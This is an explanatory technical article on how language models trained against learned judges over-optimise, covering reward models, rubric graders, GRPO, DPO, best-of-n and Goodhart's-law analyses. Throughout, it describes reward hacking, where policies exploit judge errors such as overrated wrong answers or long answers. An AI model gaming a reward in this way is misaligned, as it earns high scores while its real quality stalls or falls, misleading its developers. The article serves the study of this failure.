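# Over-optimisation against a learned judge, and the limits of self-generated preference data

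## How a judge's scores become a training signal

Over-optimisation against a learned judge is a training failure that can arise when developers train a language model to score well with a second model, the judge, which estimates how good an answer is. These estimates contain errors, and training favours answers that score highly, including those the judge overrates. Past some point, the scores keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

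The problem arises in post-training, when developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers requests. Some post-training tasks can be checked automatically, such as writing code that must pass tests. Summaries and advice have no such check, so a person or a model has to decide which of several attempts is best, and models do this at a small fraction of the price. Here, the policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. The proxy reward is the judge's score, and the gold reward is the measure of real quality that the score stands in for.

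### One prompt through the loop

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained a policy of 1.5 billion parameters against a judge of 7 billion, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics questions. In one question, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter, and the correct answer is the total they drew, 41.

For each problem, the policy samples eight answers. The judge receives the problem and one answer at a time, without the correct result, and is prompted to say whether the final answer is right, Yes or No. Wang converts $G$, the gap between the judge's raw scores for the two words, into a reward between 0 and 1 using $\sigma(aG+b)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted beforehand. At training step 57, one of the policy's answers correctly gave Peter 8 pictures and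 Quincy 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge scored it 0.82, which counted as acceptance.

Suppose four of the eight answers scored 0.82 and the other four 0.22. The mean is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so the first four are one standard deviation above the mean and the rest are one below. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the first four more probable and the others less probable. It treats the incorrect answer "31" the same as a correct answer with the same score, and nothing later corrects this because the loop never uses the true result. The process then repeats with the next prompt. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps, with eight problems per step.

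If the judge gives all eight answers the same score, none scores above the mean and the prompt provides no training signal. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore treats ties as a separate property of the reward signal. In its example, six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0. The group still provides some signal, but 15 of its 28 possible pairs are tied.

A judge can also compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, instead of scoring each answer separately. The two answers, labelled with the judge's choice, form a preference pair. A collection of such pairs is called synthetic preference data when the answers come from models and the labels from a judge. Developers can store and filter this data, then train on it later without the judge.

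### Three kinds of judge

The oldest kind is the scalar reward model. Developers take a language model and add a small output layer that turns a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ into a single number, $r(x,y)$. They train it on pairs that people or other models have already labelled, using the Bradley–Terry model of preference. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives it in this form:

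$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first of two answers is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the judge's scores for the two answers and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen answer and $r_r$ that of the rejected one. Only differences between scores matter, so adding 100 to every score would change no prediction. A high score therefore means "better than the alternatives, by the standards of the training pairs", and the data give little reason to trust the score of an answer unlike anything in those pairs.

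A developer can use a general-purpose language model as a judge by prompting it with instructions, without training it further. *LLMs-as-Judges*, a survey by Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), distinguishes pointwise judging (one answer, one score), pairwise judging (which of two is better) and listwise judging (a ranking of several). These formats often disagree when they should agree. A judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then pick B when it sees them side by side. Pairwise judgments can also be inconsistent with each other, as when a judge prefers A to B and B to C but not A to C. The choice of format therefore affects which errors enter the reward.

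Many recent systems divide the judgement using a rubric, a list of criteria specific to the prompt. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, the judge sees one criterion at a time and returns a whole number from 0 to 4, which the system divides by 4. The judge is instructed to give no credit for merely mentioning related topics, which suggests that the designers expected the policy to try this.

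The remaining kind is the fine-tuned grader, a language model with extra training in judging, which may reason before it decides. *JudgePanel* (2026) formally describes such a judge as a model that generates a reasoning trace and then a verdict. The training labels can come from other models, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), where several frontier models each apply the rubric to sample answers and the pipeline keeps their median mark for every criterion. The grader then receives one reward for well-formed output and another for matching the retained values and marks, but no direct reward for its free-form reasoning. Taking the median removes a mistake made by one model, but if most of the models make the same mistake, the grader is trained to repeat it.

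Opinions differ on whether the extra training is worth it. Lambert thinks developers can generally skip it unless the task depends on private information, since the leading models already get extensive training as judges.

### What the policy maximises

Most methods in this area pursue some version of one objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

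The first term is the average proxy reward of the answers that the policy $\pi$ produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage of training. The KL divergence measures this distance in nats. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. The constant $\beta$ is the penalty per nat. Some runs, including Wang's, omit the penalty.

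The objective has an exact solution, and it is worth a look because it shows what a judge's error costs:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Here $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula multiplies each answer's original probability by $\exp(\text{score}/\beta)$. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the judge overrates one answer by 0.3, that answer becomes $e^3$, or about twenty, times as likely relative to the others as it would be with a correct score. Halving $\beta$ raises the factor to about four hundred. Real training never reaches this optimum exactly, but it moves the model towards it.

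Best-of-$n$ is the simplest way to optimise against a judge. The policy samples $n$ answers, the judge scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's weights, though developers can then fine-tune the policy on the winners, a procedure usually known as rejection sampling. Choosing the best of $n$ still shifts the distribution of answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the KL divergence from the original policy as $\log n - (n-1)/n$ nats. This is about 6 nats for a thousand samples and only about 10 for sixty thousand, so the distribution stays fairly close to the original policy even when $n$ is large.

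GRPO, short for group relative policy optimisation, is the reinforcement learning method of the worked example. An older method, PPO, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect, and so whether an answer did better than expected. GRPO compares each answer with its siblings instead. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

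for a group of $G$ answers, and every token of the answer gets that same value. A clipping rule stops any one batch from changing the policy too much. The division has a side effect that matters with an imperfect judge. If seven answers score 0.80 and the eighth scores 0.81, the eighth gets an advantage of about 2.6, exactly what it would get if it led by half a point. A difference that may be nothing but judge error becomes a full-sized lesson.

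DPO, direct preference optimisation, does without sampling and scoring during training. It runs the exact solution backwards. If a policy is optimal for some reward, then that reward must equal $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term common to all answers to the prompt. Put this into the Bradley–Terry formula and the common term cancels, which leaves a loss that contains only the policy, the frozen reference and the labelled pair:

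$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Training widens the gap between the chosen answer $y_c$ and the rejected answer $y_r$. In this basic form, each pair records only which answer the judge preferred, so a near-tie counts as much as a confident verdict. Because the pairs are fixed, training can't find new answers that the judge overrates, and the policy can learn only from errors already in the labels. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start by training on synthetic preference data with DPO or a related method, but notes that several comparisons put reinforcement learning slightly ahead.

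### Why laboratories use judge labels

Price is the obvious reason to use a model's labels instead of human ones. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a frontier model costs less than a cent. *Autorubric* (2026) trains a policy on about 320 prompts, each with about seven criteria to check, for 50 steps and five passes over the data. The judge cost roughly 12 dollars in total, enough for a dozen human comparisons at Lambert's lowest price.

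Reinforcement learning adds a practical difficulty because it requires judgements on answers the model has just generated. Even a small run like Wang's, with 64 answers per step, requires 9,600 judgements over 150 steps. People could label data for a reward model in advance, which was the standard arrangement for years, but they can hardly judge every new answer during training.

The practice goes back to Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic published in 2022, in which a model used a written principle to choose between two answers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a recent version. The laboratory uses rules and tests where a program can check the result. For tasks that are harder to check, it has stopped using scalar reward models and the large-scale human annotation they required. Instead,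 it writes rubrics, and a generative reward model, which is a language model that reasons before giving a score, applies them to the policy's output. The policy network itself acts as this judge, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. (The problems with models judging their own answers are discussed later.) DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring" from a minimal set of human annotations, but this is the developer's assessment of its own system. Scoring that is robust on the policy's current answers may also become less reliable as further training changes those answers.

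The earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek-V3's own judgements, combined by voting, as feedback on its answers to open-ended questions. On RewardBench, which tests whether a judge picks the better of two answers, the model scored 87.0 on average, and 89.6 with a majority vote over six verdicts.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. This matters for over-optimisation because much of the noise averages out with enough labels, but bias is consistent, so a policy that drifts towards it is rewarded at every step.

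### Accuracy and calibration

Suppose two judges each score ten answers, and each score is meant to be the probability that the answer is correct. Both judges accept any answer they score at 0.5 or above.

| Answer | Correct? | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.6 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.6 |
| 4 | yes | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| 5 | yes | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 6 | no | 0.95 | 0.6 |
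| 7 | no | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| 8 | no | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 9 | no | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 10 | no | 0.01 | 0.4 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Judge A gets eight of ten right, wrongly rejecting answer 5 and wrongly accepting answer 6, and Judge B gets six of ten right. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that a judge accepts, 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The Youden index is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, 0.6 for A and 0.2 for B. A judge that accepted answers at random would have an index of zero.

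Unlike all of these measures, AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, does not depend on where the threshold lies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Judge A orders 24 of the table's 25 such pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.96, while Judge B's AUC is 0.60.

Calibration is separate from how well a judge distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. A judge is well calibrated if, among the answers it scores at 0.6, about 60% are correct, and likewise for other scores. Judge B is perfectly calibrated, since three of its five answers at 0.6 are correct and two of its five at 0.4, but it distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones poorly. Judge A does this much better but is badly overconfident. Its five accepted answers have an average score of 0.97, but one is wrong,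 and its five rejected answers average about 0.02, but one is correct.

How much calibration matters depends on how developers use the scores. Best-of-n uses only their order, so Judge A's overconfidence does no harm there. GRPO divides by the scores' standard deviation, which removes any uniform stretching. But in the KL-regularised objective, doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so an overconfident judge weakens the KL penalty. Calibration matters most when developers use the scores as probabilities, for instance to decide which labels to trust.

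These figures depend on the policy that wrote the answers as well as on the judge. Before training began, Wang measured three judges from the same model family, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy, their AUCs were 0.74, 0.84 and 0.89. All three did worse on answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with AUCs of 0.68, 0.81 and 0.87. When Wang set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct answers, the smallest judge also accepted 45% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, and the largest accepted 16%. The judge's error rates change during training because the policy's answers change.

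### Experiments with a stand-in for truth

Studying over-optimisation requires measuring the gold reward repeatedly during training. Using human labels for this soon becomes too expensive, because the effects are small and a reliable curve needs many points with many labels each. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. This gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for validation. They used the rest to train proxy judges of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against those proxies. They could score the policies' answers with the gold judge at any point without paying for more human labels, and so trace how gold reward rises and then falls.

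An answer key can fill the same role. Wang's judges don't have the correct answers to the GSM8K problems, but the experimenter does and can check the answers the judge accepts against them. As a control, Wang repeated the training recipe with the key as the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on unseen problems rose by 5.4 percentage points, whereas judge rewards had brought no detectable gain, so the judge had held that policy's accuracy back. The smaller policy showed no detectable gain with either reward, so its flat accuracy under a judge isn't evidence against the judge.

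A weaker variant uses a second judge after training. In *Autorubric*, one model supplied the rewards and a different one graded new answers from the trained model and its earlier version. The second judge's results agreed in direction with the first's, but the check had changed both the answers and the judge, and the paper treats it as inconclusive.

Each stand-in misjudges some answers. Even an answer key needs a program to find the final number in the text. Wang checked 300 answers that the judge had accepted and the key had marked wrong, from runs in which the policy's formatting had drifted, and found that 17 had been marked wrong because the program made a mistake. The key also covers only the final number, so a correct number after muddled reasoning counts as a success.

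A gold reward model has a deeper limitation, because it is also a learned judge. If it shares a weakness with the proxy, such as scoring long answers too highly, then a policy that exploits the weakness appears to improve on both measures. Gao and colleagues built gold and proxy on the same GPT-3 architecture, which makes shared weaknesses more likely. Their gold judge was also more consistent than any group of people. It always labelled the higher-scoring answer as the better one, however narrow the margin, whereas human raters disagree with one another and with themselves. This design can show that optimising an imperfect copy of a standard eventually damages performance on that standard, and how the damage varies with the size of the copy or the amount of data. It can't show at how many nats human approval would peak, or how many people would have caught the mistake in the last sum of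 the answer about Quincy's pictures.

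## How true quality rises and then falls under optimisation

### The best score is partly luck

Suppose a policy writes ten answers of equal quality, and a judge scores each with some random error. The scores differ only because of the errors, so the top-scoring answer is the one the judge overrates most. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, derives this for any procedure that keeps the highest-scoring item, whether the item is a bid at an auction or a model's answer. Economists call this the winner's curse. When several companies estimate the value of the same oil lease, the highest estimate wins, and it is usually too high. Even if the judge is unbiased, so that each score is right on average, the winning score will be too high on average.

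Real answers do differ in quality, so a top score reflects both merit and luck. Let $r = g + e$, where $r$ is the judge's score, $g$ is the gold reward and $e$ is an independent error, with $g$ and $e$ both normally distributed. The reliability of the scores is the share of their variance that comes from real quality:

$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{\mathrm{Var}(g)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

An answer that scores $x$ points above average is expected to be only $\lambda x$ points better than average. The best of $n$ scores lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above the mean, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse best-of-n. The formula slightly overestimates at practical sizes, giving 3.0 for a hundred answers when the exact figure is 2.5.

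If a judge's errors vary as much as real quality does, each with a standard deviation of 1, then $\lambda$ is 0.5. The highest-scoring of 100 answers scores about 3.5 points above average but is only 1.8 points better in real quality. With 1,000 answers, the winner scores 4.6 points above average and is 2.3 points better. As the number of answers grows, both the winner's real quality and the judge's overestimate of it increase.

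*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same overstatement for systems that propose changes to themselves and keep the one that measures best. Accepting a change only if it measures as an improvement can make the overstatement worse. Suppose a change does one unit of harm, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The system accepts the change only when the error exceeds one unit. The error then averages 1.53 units, so the accepted harmful changes look like gains of about half a unit.

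Gao and colleagues point out that if a judge's errors were always like those in the formula, gold reward would keep rising with proxy reward, but more slowly. In their experiments, gold reward rose and then fell.

### The measured curves

Gao and colleagues optimised a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against their proxy judges, using either best-of-n, with up to 60,000 answers per prompt in the largest experiment, or reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. They scored the results with the gold judge, on a scale where the original policy averages zero and gold scores have a standard deviation of one.

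KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so they took its square root, $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, as the distance from the original policy. Gold reward then followed two simple formulas:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

In both formulas, $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises and $\beta$ sets how soon it stops rising. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty constant in the training objective.) The researchers chose the formulas because they fitted the data, rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to $n$ = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it can't be right very close to that point.

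Setting the derivatives to zero locates the peaks. For best-of-n, $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

For reinforcement learning, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, which gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta\, e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Best-of-n has lost its whole gain by twice the peak distance, and reinforcement learning by about 2.7 times the peak distance.

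The peak depends strongly on $\beta$. As an illustration, suppose two judges both have $\alpha$ = 1, but $\beta$ is 0.2 for the better judge and 0.4 for the worse one. The better judge's peak is a gain of 1.25 at $d$ = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes $n$ near 1,400. The worse judge's peak is a gain of 0.625 at $d$ = 1.25, which takes $n$ near 12.

| Answers sampled | Distance $d$ | Gain, $\beta$ = 0.2 | Gain, $\beta$ = 0.4 |
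|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Doubling $\beta$ halves the best achievable gain but cuts the best $n$ more than a hundredfold. A developer who found that 1,400 samples worked well with the better judge, and then used the same number with the worse one, would get answers no better than the first sample. Using too many samples does less harm with the better judge, where the gain falls by less than a tenth between 1,400 and 60,000 samples.

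Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to $\beta$, because $\beta$ appears in an exponent. With $\alpha$ = 1, raising $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from about 20 nats to about 7 and lowers the gain at the peak from 1.8 to 1.4.

These are averages, and results for single prompts are much more erratic. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten samples, a 12-million-parameter judge picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23. From a hundred, it picked an answer about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 but the gold judge scored well below the sponge. From 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which the gold judge scored even higher than the sponge. Few people would agree with that ranking, so the gold judge's scores for single answers may also be unreliable.

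### What moves the peak

Larger judges gave higher peaks. Gao and colleagues held the policy and the data fixed while they varied the judge's size. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every judge and only $\beta$ fell as judges grew. In these experiments, then, a larger judge didn't make early reinforcement learning more productive so much as let it go on for longer. (Experiments since 2024 with larger judges come later.)

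More data also helped, but the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave a substantially higher one. There was weak evidence that judges with the same loss on held-out comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, whether they reached that loss through size or data.

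A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less than one of 1.2 billion because it started from better answers, but gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was about the same. The similarity surprised the researchers, since one might expect a more capable policy to find a judge's mistakes sooner. Results from only two policy sizes are thin evidence that policy size doesn't matter.

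Reinforcement learning also reaches its peak gold reward at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does. Best-of-n stays near the original policy, while reinforcement learning changes the policy a little more at every step, in ways that may not affect either reward. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to the other. The two methods look much more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher gold reward before the decline.

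### Levelling off and getting worse

When optimisation stops helping, real quality may level off or fall. Levelling off wastes computing time, while a fall means the final model is worse than one the developer already had. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and find that which one occurs depends on how the judge's errors are distributed.

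A simple example shows how true quality can plateau as selection becomes stricter. Let quality be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the judge add an error from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.2. For any threshold $m$ above 1, an answer of quality $g$ scores above it with probability $e^{-5(m-g)}$. Raising the threshold by 0.1 multiplies that probability by $e^{-0.5}$ for every answer, so the mix of answers that pass stays the same. Their average quality stays at about 0.81, however high the threshold.

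With normally distributed errors, expected quality rises in a straight line with the score, so there isn't even a plateau. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends this to errors correlated with quality. If quality has variance $a$, the error has variance $b$ and their covariance is $c$, the line's slope is $(a+c)/(a+b+2c)$. Correlation changes the slope but the line stays straight, so quality can't rise at first and fall later. The hump in the measured curves requires a judge whose errors at the top of its scale differ from those in the middle.

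Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, show one way this can happen when answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that right answers have scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong ones $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. In a large sample, the top score in each group is roughly its mean plus $\sqrt{2\log n}$ of its standard deviations. With few samples, the group with the higher mean tends to win. With many, the group with the wider spread does. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, the two top scores meet at a sample size $n^*$ given roughly by

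$$\sqrt{2\log n^*} = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}$$

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1.0 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, $n^*$ is about 260. Raising the standard deviation for wrong answers to 1.5 lowers $n^*$ to about 7. The formula ignores how common right answers are and doesn't give the exact peak, but it shows that a small change in spread can move the turning point a lot.

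That pattern is common in recent reward models. Yano and colleagues used six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2 to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a model with a mathematics or coding problem. Right answers scored higher on average, and the scores of wrong answers often varied more, with one of the six judges the main exception. A plausible reason is that wrong answers range from obvious nonsense to polished solutions with one bad step. Accuracy kept climbing in some settings, and levelled off or fell in others. The result shows that over-optimisation didn't end with the small judges of 2022, but all six judges have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so it doesn't show how the largest current judges behave.

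Best-of-n selects among the policy's answers without changing the policy, so true quality falls because larger samples turn up more of the answers that the judge overrates. Gao and colleagues attribute the declines they observed mostly to judges that extend a pattern too far. For example, a judge may learn from the training pairs that longer answers are better, then apply this to answers that are already too long.

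In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem that they argue shows real quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows. It can rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Developers could therefore stop searching once they had found a peak. The paper states the theorem for any bounded measure of quality, which is too general, because average quality could turn twice if the top of a judge's scale held good answers, then bad ones, then good ones again. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once along the judge's scale. That seems a fair approximation for averages over many prompts, but a poor one for a single prompt like the riddle.

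### Rare, extreme errors

A KL penalty relies on the assumption that a policy must change a great deal to earn a very high score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this assumption fails when the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $t$.

Their proof constructs a policy that exploits the tail. Pick a very high score $t$, and make answers that score above $t$ appear with probability $1/t$, leaving the policy otherwise as it was. Those answers add at least $t \times 1/t = 1$ point to the average score. The cost in KL is approximately

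$$\frac{1}{t}\,\log\frac{1/t}{P(r>t)}$$

Suppose that the original policy's chance of scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, which is a heavy tail, and that a new policy raises this chance to $1/t$. For $t$ = 1,000, the new policy produces one-in-a-billion answers once in a thousand attempts, and its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.01 nats. For $t$ = 1,000,000, the divergence is about 0.00003 nats, and the average score still goes up by at least a point. With normally distributed scores, the same change requires a divergence of about 5 nats at $t$ = 10 and 50 nats at $t$ = 100, so the KL penalty discourages it.

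In the heavy-tailed case, the policy can reach any level of proxy reward while behaving almost exactly as it did before training, and its gold reward stays at its starting level. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then gold reward grows without limit as the developer relaxes the penalty.

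The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL grow together. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case on random text. When they searched for token strings that the larger model would score too highly, the best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL for a gain of less than 0.03 points. A stronger search might find strings that are easier to exploit.

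Judges that score between 0 and 1, like many rubric graders, can't have heavy tails in this sense, because no answer can earn an enormous reward. Many answers can still score near the maximum, so *Best-of-Tails* (2026), which studies bounded scores, redefines a heavy tail as a high density of answers there. The judge's score can't separate the excellent answers in that group from the overrated ones.

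This account doesn't explain why gold reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. If real judges have light-tailed errors, and light-tailed independent errors are harmless, it shouldn't have fallen. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, and give an example. Suppose a judge scores very good and very bad answers perfectly but makes large errors on mediocre ones, equally in both directions. Its scores are right on average at every level of quality. Yet above a high enough score, almost every answer is a mediocre one that the judge overrated, because large errors are more common than outstanding answers.

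If errors are independent of quality, selecting on the score can never do worse on average than choosing at random, because a better answer is always at least as likely as a worse one to exceed any threshold. Quality can fall below its starting point only if the errors favour bad answers. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse a case where the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest when quality is lowest. Expected quality then falls to its minimum as the score rises.

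### The same curve without a separate judge

DPO and related methods also over-optimise, even though they don't use a judge during training. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of the KL constraint. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

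Win rates rose and then fell as models moved further from their starting point. When this movement was only loosely constrained, most of the largest models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to decline almost at once. The largest model trained with IPO was the most robust, with little or no decline. IPO is a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two answers in a pair, whereas DPO keeps widening it.

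The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well, so the data support a rise and then a fall more strongly than they support any exact equation. GPT-4, which judged the wins, is itself a learned judge, so the win rates are an imperfect measure of true quality.

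The obvious training statistics did not predict the decline. Among models of the same size, win rates had little or no relation to how accurately the policy's implied reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, ranked preference pairs. Smaller models relied more on length, but correcting for length changed the curves without removing the decline.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the loss constrains the policy. Each pair constrains only the relative probability of its two answers, and a dataset covers a tiny fraction of all possible answers, so even with fixed pairs a policy can drift towards answers that no label covers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and one label prefers the first to the second while another prefers the second to the first. The DPO loss is lowest when the policy treats these two equally. Splitting the probability evenly between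 them achieves that, but so does giving both of them zero and putting everything on the third answer, which has no label. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to answers outside the data.

The KL term is meant to limit this drift, but Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that it is too weak. They replace it with a stricter measure of distance, one of several remedies discussed later.

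### A ceiling set by the number of comparisons

Neither of the 2022 formulas includes the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for its effect. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a deliberately simple model.

The model starts with a large stock of possible answers. Each has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability $p$. The training data consist of $M$ pairs, chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or of which prompt will come up, with a label for the better answer in each. The original policy chooses without regard to reward and so earns $\mu$ on average. The trained policy can use the labels, but it may move no more than $K$ nats from the original.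 Its average gain $\Delta$ then obeys

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof bounds the gain once using the KL budget and once using the data, and keeps the smaller bound.

The KL half compares the trained policy with the original one.

1. The original policy's choice $J$ doesn't depend on the rewards, so its reward $R_J$ behaves like an ordinary normal draw. For any $t > 0$, the average of $e^{t(R_J-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.
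2. A standard inequality limits how far an average can move between two distributions: $\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\|Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Let $P$ be the trained policy, $Q$ the original and $f = t(R_J-\mu)$. This gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$.
3. Dividing by $t$ gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

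The data half counts the answers about which the policy can know anything.

1. $M$ pairs contain at most $2M$ different answers. The labels carry no information about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.
2. The gain is therefore at most the expected value of $Z$, the lead over $\mu$ of the best answer that is both in the data and admissible, or zero if none is above $\mu$. On average, at most $2pM$ answers are both.
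3. The average of $e^{tZ}$ is at most one plus the sum of the separate averages for those answers, and so at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$.
4. Taking logarithms gives $t\,\mathbb{E}[Z] \le \log(1+2pM) + t^2\sigma^2/2$. Choosing the best $t$, as before, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

The ceiling in this bound rises slowly as data are added. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.01$ and 100,000 comparisons, $\log(1+2pM)$ is 7.6 and the ceiling is about 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons would raise it by roughly a seventh, to about 4.45, and doubling it from 3.9 would take some 800 trillion. The KL budget can also make extra data useless. At 2 nats, the ceiling is 2 standard deviations with either 100,000 comparisons or a billion.

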